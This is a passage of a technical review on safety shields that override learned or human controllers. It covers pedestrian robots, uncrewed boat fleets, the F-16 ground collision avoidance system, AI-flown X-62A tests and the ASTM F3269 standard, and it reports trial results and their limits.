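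In simulation, the robot crossed areas with 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians who never made way for it, with 100 runs for each crowd size. It succeeded in about 95%, 92% and 82% of runs. In the largest crowd, the best competing planner succeeded in 64%. Routes and travel times were similar in the runs that every method completed, so the shielded robot did not succeed by taking long detours. Some failures probably happened because two pedestrians closed in from different sides, and the robot could avoid each one only by moving into the path of the other. A shield that assesses pedestrians one at a time can miss this. *NavRL* (2024) also reports simulations in which a shield consistently reduced collisions for a robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, particularly where the obstacles moved.

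The hardware evidence for Derajić's pedestrian shield comes from demonstrations. In one run, the delivery robot passed pedestrians without a collision, although the barrier value again went briefly negative and the robot relied on its margin. In another test, which covered a single scenario, a small drone flew among five moving drones. It avoided them all with the shield but collided when it used either of two conventional barrier filters.

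Derajić counted outcomes for a related design, in which the planner uses a learned safe set and no separate shield checks its commands. A real robot that could stop met one or two crossing pedestrians in each of ten trials. It completed all ten without a collision, compared with four to seven for three other planners. In one trial it slowed down, let the pedestrian pass and continued.

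## Boats on open water: what field trials have tested

Indoor trials leave out wind, currents and other people's boats. On open water, engineers have tested shields on fleets of small uncrewed boats, some of which followed learned behaviours, and reported no collisions. Other groups have tested learned controllers on open water without a shield. A brief literature search found no trial on water that ran the same learned policy with and without a shield, so it is still unknown how many collisions shields prevent there.

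### Planning for the worst move of every other boat

The predictive filter on the simulated ship predicted that other vessels would hold their course, and it failed when one of them turned. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues instead assume that any other vessel may turn towards the boat at full speed at any moment. The boats don't have to share their plans, so the shield can also operate near vessels with human crews.

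For each neighbouring vessel, the barrier function is

h = D² − r²,

where D is the distance between the two vessels and r is a safety radius, usually 15 m. Paine and colleagues measure D between two "control points", each 2 m in front of the point about which its vessel turns. This lets the shield steer the boat as well as slow it down. With the settings from their tests, the condition for two boats heading straight at each other is

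2D(v + w) ≤ D² − 225,

where v is the boat's own speed and w is the highest speed at which the neighbour could approach.

Suppose w is 2 m/s. At a distance of 20 m, the boat may approach at up to 2.4 m/s. The limit falls to 0.75 m/s at 18 m, and at 17 m the boat has to back away slowly. The same limits apply to a neighbour at anchor, because it could start moving. The boat would stop about 17 m from it, only slightly farther away than the 15 m it would otherwise keep. If the neighbour could move at 10 m/s, the boat would have to stop 28 m away.

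The method assumes that the boat knows the position and heading of every neighbour, and that it knows, or safely overestimates, each neighbour's top speed and turning rate. It also assumes that the boat can move its control point at least as fast as any neighbour can move its own.

The last assumption excludes a slow survey boat among speedboats. A boat can partly satisfy it by turning, since turning at 57 degrees per second moves a point 2 m ahead sideways at 2 m/s. But turning can shift that point by at most 4 m, and the hull stays where it is.

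The shield also models changes in the boat's speed as instantaneous, so the safety radius has to cover the stopping distance. Paine and colleagues chose this simple model because a boat cannot know the mass or motor commands of its neighbours.

Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for example when several neighbours surround the boat or wind pushes it inside the radius. The shield then relaxes the conditions it cannot meet, at a high penalty, much as the ship's filter did with its soft constraints.

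### The shield, the traffic rules, or both

Paine and colleagues tested the shield in simulation on a task they call a joust. Boats start around a 64-metre circle and all cross it at the same time, each at a preferred speed between 1 and 2 m/s. Hand-written behaviours steer the boats, so the test involves no learned policy. One optional behaviour follows the COLREGs, the traffic rules at sea.

| 100,000 simulated encounters | Closer than 10 m | Closer than 3 m (collision) | Extra time | Extra distance |
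|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Shield only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The shield eliminated collisions, and with the traffic rules added, it barely reduced efficiency. Extra time and distance are measured against a crossing with no other boats.

The last two columns also show how the boats avoided each other. With only the traffic rules, the boats took 22% longer to travel a route 3.6% longer, so their average speed was about 15% below normal. They mostly slowed down and let others pass. With only the shield, time and distance rose by about the same amount, so the boats kept their speed and swerved. The traffic rules specify how to handle one other vessel at a time, which helps explain why they were not enough in a crowded circle.

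The shield had a radius of 15 m but did not always keep boats that far apart. With the shield alone, boats came within 10 m of each other, a near miss, 174 times. Even if the two boats' control points made the gap look 4 m larger, these encounters were still inside the radius. Drift is an unlikely cause, because the simulated wind and waves moved the boats at only 0.01 to 0.02 m/s. Momentum and conflicting constraints from several neighbouring boats are more plausible. No boats collided, because the threshold for a collision was 7 m closer than the threshold for a near miss.

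### An hour on the water with a crewed boat

Paine and colleagues then ran the joust with three uncrewed boats (a Heron, a BlueBoat and a 16-foot WAM-V) and a small boat with a human driver. The driver deliberately ignored the traffic rules at times and tried to go straight across. The boats completed several rounds over about an hour, and the uncrewed ones avoided each other and the crewed boat.

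The shield was on in every round, either alone or with the traffic rules. The paper doesn't report the number of encounters, the closest distances or the crossing times for the trials on the water. In the simulation, boats without the shield collided about once in 2,900 encounters. Ten rounds with four boats contain at most 60 pairings, so an hour without a collision would be likely even without a shield, although the driver's behaviour made these encounters harder.

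In one round with the shield alone, the WAM-V made several sharp turns before turning round completely, which Paine and colleagues give as an example of a safe but inefficient route. The boat's set-up probably contributed. It had a 20 m safety radius because it was the largest boat, and it could turn sharply by using different thrust on each side. The researchers had restricted the two smaller boats to imitate vessels that steer by swivelling their thrust, which turn less sharply.

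### Learned rescue behaviours under a shield

Citing a study then under review, Paine and colleagues also report that the shield protected larger fleets running learned behaviours, and that the people supervising those fleets felt less stress. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues, 2026) very probably describes the same experiments under a new title. The two papers share two authors, and Paine's slides, *MOOS-IvP-Multi*, preview a joint 2025 experiment with Gonzalez.

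The boats had to rescue simulated swimmers in a 100 by 60 m stretch of river. A boat rescued a swimmer by coming close enough to the swimmer's assigned position. Each boat had a small neural network that took in a summary of the swimmers and boats in eight directions and output a speed and a heading.

Gonzalez and colleagues trained the networks by evolution instead of reinforcement learning. They tested teams of networks in 30,000 simulated missions, kept the better ones and randomly changed them to produce the next generation. A boat earned credit only for swimmers the team would have missed without it, which discouraged two boats from chasing the same swimmer.

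On the water, each boat's software blended the network's choice with two hand-written behaviours, one for following the traffic rules and one for staying in the area. A barrier shield with a radius of 13 m then checked the resulting command. The researchers compared the learned behaviour with a hand-designed one that steers the boat toward the average position of the swimmers it senses. In half of the four-boat runs, a human driver deliberately got in the way.

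| Shield on in all runs | 8 boats, learned | 8 boats, hand-designed | 4 boats, learned | 4 boats, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average rescued in 300 s | 37.0 of 40 | 38.3 of 40 | 18.3 of 20 | 19.0 of 20 |
| Average time to rescue all | 503 s | 327 s | 331 s | 304 s |
| Encounters at 4–8 m | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Encounters under 4 m | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

With eight boats, the learned team took longer to rescue everyone in all three trials, but its boats travelled 20% less distance in total. It also had fewer encounters under 4 m (3 against 8 across all runs), though this could be chance. Both teams had the shield on, so any real difference comes from the teams' underlying behaviours.

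The boats came within 8 m of each other 51 times in 14 runs, although the shield was supposed to keep them 13 m apart. In 11 of those encounters the gap was under 4 m, and the joust simulation would have counted anything under 3 m as a collision. The area was crowded. Eight boats spread evenly over it would be about 27 m apart, and boats that share a target cannot spread out evenly. Gonzalez and colleagues add that river currents can push the boats towards each other. They report that the boats avoided collisions, but 14 runs without a collision are compatible with collisions in up to 19% of runs.

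The shield stayed on throughout the trials on the water, because a collision could have damaged the boats. The trials therefore show that learned behaviours can complete a mission under a shield, but they don't show how many collisions the shield prevented or how many rescues it delayed.

In a separate simulation, four rescue boats worked among eight others that got in their way. The researchers varied how much weight the traffic rules had relative to the learned behaviour. The boats rescued the most swimmers under settings that also produced more near misses.

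### Learned controllers without a shield

Three other groups have tested learned boat control on water, without a shield. Their trials measure how much a boat's behaviour in the field differs from simulation. This matters for shields because most shields rely on a similar model of the boat.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025), Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues trained a policy to steer a boat over floating waste and catch it in a net between the hulls. During training, they varied the simulated boat's drag, balance and thrust, and added random pushes. In simulation, the policy succeeded almost every time, even when they shifted the boat's centre of mass by 12.5 cm.

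Batista and colleagues also ran the boat on the water with a 4 kg weight on one side and an off-centre net full of bottles. The extra load increased the learned policy's travel time by 14%, and a model predictive controller's by about as much. The policy kept to a straighter path, but its energy use rose by 27%, compared with 9% for the predictive controller. There were no obstacles, and the team reports no success rate for the field tests.

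The policy had much more trouble turning on the spot than in simulation, and it overshot nearby targets that were off to one side. The researchers used an oscilloscope to trace this to the boat's motor electronics, which limit how fast the thrust can change. Going from full reverse to full forward took about two seconds, a delay the simulator did not include.

The group that simulated the water-monitoring boat has also tested a learned policy on a real one. In *Depth-constrained ASV navigation with deep RL and limited sensing*, Zhalehmehrabi, Meli and colleagues (2025) used a boat with a single echosounder, which measures the depth directly below the hull. The boat had to reach a target while avoiding the shore and water deeper than a set limit. Software built up an estimate of the nearby lake bed from past readings and passed it to the policy.

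In simulation, this estimate raised the success rate from 55% to 76%. A policy that knew the true slope of the bed reached 86%. On the water, the boat succeeded in four of five runs. In the other, it broke the depth limit because the echosounder's sampling rate fluctuated. The small onboard computer sometimes fell behind, and the boat also faced communication delays that the simulator had left out.

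Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy to steer many different boats along a path. The policy estimates how a boat responds from its recent commands and movements. They tested the policy, without retraining it, on two real boats weighing 22 kg and 5 kg, on a rounded rectangular path at 0.6 m/s.

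The table compares simulation and water for the studies that measured both. The rescue figures come from the shielded fleets.

| | Simulation | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-limited boat, success | 76% | 4 of 5 runs |
| Depth-limited boat, efficiency score | 0.745 | 0.530 |
| Cross-platform policy, average position error | 0.84 cm | 4.0 cm on both boats |
| Predictive controller tuned to each boat, position error | 0.33 cm | 4.6 and 4.1 cm |
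| Eight-boat team, swimmers rescued | 40 of 40 | 36 to 38 |
| Four-boat team, swimmers rescued | about 17 of 20 | 17 to 19 |

Success rates did not clearly fall, but the field samples are tiny. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. The efficiency score, which is the success rate divided by episode length, fell by 29%. If the trips were otherwise comparable, those on the water took nearly 50% longer. The eight-boat team rescued slightly fewer swimmers than in simulation, but the researchers had added the shield for the water trials, so either the river or the shield could be responsible.

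From simulation to open water, position errors grew about fivefold for the cross-platform policy and 12- to 14-fold for the predictive controller. The simulated tests had no wind, current or delay, so these ratios overstate the gap a more realistic simulator would leave. As with the indoor robot, the simulated ranking did not carry over, and the predictive controller lost its clear lead in accuracy.

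Even so, an error of 4 cm is tiny next to a safety radius of 13 or 15 m. Path-following error probably doesn't limit a shield on a slow boat with precise satellite positioning. Sensors, delays and other vessels can cause errors of several metres.

*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy on a much larger vessel, a 17-ton uncrewed boat in congested waters. The researchers trained the policy in simulation to choose among 18 headings, with a shield placed before the policy to mask headings likely to cause a collision. They then ran it on the vessel without further training, and believe this was the first successful trial of its kind at that scale.

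### How conditions on the water break a shield's assumptions

Wind and current make the *motion model* less accurate. Batista and colleagues let their boat drift for eight minutes with the motors idle, and it reached 0.34 m/s, a fifth of its top speed. That is at least 17 times the disturbance in the joust simulation. If a predictive filter planned 25 seconds ahead without accounting for drift at that speed, its predicted position for the boat would be off by 8.5 m at the end of the plan, more than the 5 m safety distance that the simulated ship's filter adds.

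A barrier function works better against a steady drift, as in the example of the robot and the wall. With the joust settings and a fixed obstacle, a drift of 0.34 m/s would push the boat only about 0.34 m inside the 15 m radius, provided the boat has enough thrust in the right direction. A boat drifting sideways may not. A steady current also matters less between two similar boats, since it carries both along together.

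A shield can also estimate the drift while the boat moves. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) tests a method on a Heron that does this and uses the estimate to calculate where the boat could go next. The need for such a method may not show up in simulation. In *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2026) treat currents as roughly constant and leave out wave forces and the boat's rolling and pitching, which they consider reasonable for sheltered inland water.

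The shield relies on known obstacle positions, but reflections, blind spots and sparse sonar can leave those positions wrong or missing. Sunlight reflected off the water can cause errors in camera detection, and Lesy and colleagues point out that bridges and port structures can block a sensor's view. A downward-facing echosounder detects a shallow patch only when the boat is already above it. If readings stop for two seconds while the boat is moving at 1 m/s, it crosses 2 m of unmeasured water. The depth-limited boat's software fills such gaps by assuming a smooth bed, and Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues warn that submerged rocks could make this method fail.

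A shield can widen its safety margin when a position is uncertain, but the sensor software's estimate of that uncertainty may also be wrong. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier that grows with the estimated uncertainty and a training method that gives less weight to unreliable estimates. The simulated boat succeeded in 82% of episodes among ten other ships, more ships than it had met in training. Those ships all moved in straight lines at constant speed, so the test did not include sudden turns.

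A delay breaks the assumption that the boat has time to react. If the thrust of the waste-catching boat changes at a steady rate, its propellers still push forwards for the first second after a shield orders full reverse from full forward. Two such boats approaching each other at 2 m/s each would get about 4 m closer in that time. The joust boats had 12 m between their safety radius and a collision, which was enough room for this, but a shield with a 5 m margin would have only about 1 m left. Jiang and colleagues trained their policy with delays of up to 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the 2 seconds this boat needs for a full reversal.

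Engineers can add a known delay to the shield's model. Finding the delay is harder, because a slow motor, a heavy hull and unexpected drag can all look the same in the boat's track. Batista and colleagues had to measure the electrical signals to tell these causes apart.

Other vessels can move in ways the shield doesn't predict, as the turning vessel did in the simulations built on real charts. Planning for the other vessel's worst possible move removes this weakness, but it requires more room and works only while the boat can get out of the way fast enough. The 51 close encounters on the river suggest that in crowded water, even a worst-case shield may have only a least bad command to choose.

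### Measuring what a shield adds on water

Collisions between working boats are too rare for a short trial to compare rates with and without the shield. At the rate in the joust simulation, researchers would need nearly 9,000 encounters without the shield to expect three collisions. Near misses are much more common. Per 1,000 simulated encounters, boats came within 10 m of each other about nine times with the traffic rules alone and about 0.1 times with the rules and the shield. If a round with four boats takes 90 seconds and contains six pairings, 1,000 encounters take a little over four hours. A learned policy would have its own rates, but a trial of a few days could probably measure them.

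The risk to the boats is a good reason not to switch the shield off, but researchers could avoid most of that risk by using virtual obstacles. Gonzalez and colleagues already used swimmers that existed only in software. A boat on a real river could likewise steer among simulated rocks and vessels, with and without the shield, from the same starting points. The trial would include real currents, momentum and motor delays, but hitting a simulated obstacle would not damage the boat. It would not test the sensors, which would need a separate trial with soft obstacles such as foam buoys.

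## Aircraft that take over from a pilot or a learned controller

The US Air Force has used a shield called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in daily service on its F-16 fighters since 2014 and credits it with saving 12 pilots. Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, not a learned policy. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, but with a different safety system and a human on board ready to take over.

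### Waiting for the last moment to pull up

Auto GCAS prevents crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides for NASA, describes how the system scans a digital terrain map around the aircraft's path and builds a profile of the highest ground at each distance. The system also predicts the path of a recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot carries out the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

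*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls this an *implicit simplex* design. "Implicit" means the system checks whether a state is safe by simulating a backup manoeuvre, and "simplex" means it switches fully to that manoeuvre instead of adjusting the pilot's command.

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height per second. If the delay and the roll take one second, the jet drops 100 m in that time, then another 134 m while a steady 5-g pull levels it out. The system must therefore begin the recovery about 235 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors. If it acted two seconds earlier, at 435 m, it would interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end safely.

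Acting late keeps unnecessary overrides rare but leaves little room for errors in the map, the aircraft's position or the autopilot. Skoog's flight tests therefore measured how much each contributed to the total error.

### Preventing collisions came third

Skoog ranks the design priorities in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system manoeuvres only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
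2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

This order makes sense because pilots can switch off or distrust a safety system that keeps interrupting them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), a study involving test pilots, uses the term "nuisance budget" in this context. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers, partly to reduce unwanted activations. None of these accounts gives the rate of unwanted activations in service, so the drawbacks of the overrides are much less well documented than the benefits.

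According to Skoog, by 2009 a research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years of testing, with over 40 evaluation pilots. The system had also saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995. Air Combat Command reports a further 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, in 103 flights completed in 2010. If those 1,670 recoveries were independent and typical of service, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.18%.

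According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says the system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. A "save" is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is a fairly safe judgement when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. But the counts don't include flying hours or the number of crashes that happened despite the system, so they can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

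### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental flight software. In December 2022, AFRL and partners flew 12 tests in which AI controllers manoeuvred it against simulated opponents. Dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot followed in 2023 (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

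The controllers flew with several safeguards. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that automatic "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. That pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, reports that test rules also required the aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

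The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which a human could not have enforced the separation rule at the last moment. Kohler reports passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft would cover 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds.

A safety trip ends the controller's attempt, unlike Auto GCAS. This is acceptable in a test, but a delivery robot that handed over to a human at every hazard would rarely finish its job. Kohler says the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but gives no count of the automatic trips with that claim.

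### From simulation to flight and back

Shield AI trained its controllers by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. It then tested them in more detailed simulations and on aircraft hardware before supervised flights. To qualify, a controller had to win more than 90% of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones.

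*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US military's research agency DARPA, says the programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved at least a year. The first flights had no major problems but differed from simulation in some ways that DARPA does not specify.

Shield AI reports that test pilots found its controller closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance. This resembles the barrier condition for the robot and the wall, where the speed limit falls as the gap shrinks. Shield AI put the rule into training instead of into a shield, and reports that precision and safety improved on later flights.

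Because the safety trips don't depend on how the controller works, AFRL's team could correct a controller after one flight and fly it again within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes similarly fast updates to the AI software in newer tests, based on lessons from flight.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, as it would in real combat. The public accounts also include no comparison with flights where the safety system was off.

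### A gentler override on the same jet

An abrupt switch to a backup manoeuvre is hard on a pilot who is awake. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual alternative on the X-62A in September 2024, again with a human pilot. Their shield simulates a level 180-degree turn and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the two commands:

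command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the backup's share is 5% at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and 100% at h = 0. With a larger β, the share stays small until h is closer to 0, then rises more steeply.

In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the shield's model assumes.

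The shield also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. So gentle intervention has drawbacks too, and designers still have to choose how early the shield should act.

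*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a barrier-based shield to supervise a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It tested the combination only in simulation, using a model of the X-62A aircraft built from flight data.

### What a shield teaches the controller it protects

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect shield does not reduce performance in the long run, but their theorem does not cover how the policy behaves without the shield. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this with 880 trained agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. In their main task, a simulated spacecraft must dock at no more than 0.2 m/s while obeying a speed limit that falls as it approaches.

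The table shows results in two dimensions for a simplex shield with a safe set defined in advance. Each figure is an average over ten agents, with 100 episodes each.

| Training with PPO | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Steps over the speed limit, shield off | Episode length in steps, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| Penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
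| Shield | 85% | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Shield and penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |

Without the shield, the agents trained with only a shield broke the speed limit on two-thirds of their steps, although they seem able to do without it if judged by success alone. The penalty nearly eliminated speeding and slightly raised success, though docking took three times as long.

Agents depended much more on a shield that simulated its backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does. Those trained with that shield and no penalty docked in 92% of episodes with it on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the shield on (89%) and off (92%). Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence varied with the random seed, so it could easily go unnoticed in a handful of training runs.

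They also found that simplex shields generally produced better agents than barrier-type filters, which make small corrections. They attribute this to the agent exploring more on its own, because a simplex shield intervenes only at the last moment. Late intervention may therefore help a learner for much the same reason it suits a pilot. The evidence is limited to simple simulated tasks. Agents trained without a shield but with a penalty were also consistently among the best, though such training is an option only where crashes do no harm.

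More recent results are more favourable to shields. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers chose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Without the shield and its penalty, the controller for a simulated quadrotor waited an average of 0.222 seconds instead of 0.281, and kept the quadrotor less steady.

### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes how to put a shield around a function that nobody has verified to normal aviation standards. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The unverified function can be a neural network, and one appendix covers a machine-learning autopilot. The pilot is the unverified function in another appendix, which covers ground collision avoidance.

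The engineer builds four trusted parts around this function. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor looks for danger, a recovery function supplies a safe command, and a switch selects which command the aircraft follows. The engineer must develop these parts to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, and must handle failures in them. Other requirements cover the delay between a sensor reading and completed recovery, and harmful jolts when control switches.

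The standard also requires the engineer to calculate the shield's *coverage* and use the shield only there. Coverage consists of the conditions in which some monitor can detect the danger and some recovery can deal with it:

coverage = (conditions covered by any monitor) ∩ (conditions covered by any recovery).

For example, if a boat's camera detects obstacles only in daylight and its stopping manoeuvre works only in currents below 0.3 m/s, the shield covers only daylight trips in such currents. By this test, the simulated ship's filter did not cover traffic that turns suddenly, because its monitor modelled traffic as moving in straight lines.

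ASTM recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not require one or set a number for it. It also advises against switching rapidly back and forth, and against using a shield to make up for a poorly designed controller. An operator may upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would suit a policy that engineers retrain often.

### What small robots can borrow

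The test method carries over well to robots. Skoog measured safety as *available reaction time*, which is how much longer the aircraft could have delayed its recovery and still cleared the ground. The test crews simulated every run first, started with at least 4 seconds to spare, and reduced this in steps to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds. A boat travelling at 3 m/s towards a foam barrier could at first begin its recovery 12 m earlier than necessary, then reduce that margin in steps to 4.5 m. This would reveal a slow motor or an inaccurate model before the boat hit anything.

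The shield designs also work on aircraft when the vehicle and the boundary are well known. Singletary and colleagues describe earlier outdoor tests in which a quadrotor with the same kind of shield stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence. The fence's position was exact, and the drone could brake to a hover.

A small boat or a delivery robot usually has neither a thoroughly tested motion model nor a complete map. Engineers have studied the F-16 for decades, and one recovery model can serve hundreds of similar aircraft, whereas a boat responds differently when someone loads a heavy sampler on one side. Mountains stay in their mapped positions, but a harbour contains moored boats, floating logs and uncharted rocks. A boat in a narrow channel may also have no free direction to escape in, while a jet can nearly always climb.

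Avoiding moving traffic is difficult even for the Air Force. By 2017, AFRL had flight-tested a version of its system that also prevents mid-air collisions, but could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link to share their positions. A swimmer or a rowing boat won't have such a link either, so a small robot has to rely on its own sensors to avoid them.

Robots have an advantage over aircraft because they are cheap and can often stop. A team can afford to run a small robot into foam hundreds of times, with the shield on and off, but no one would test a fighter jet by crashing it repeatedly.
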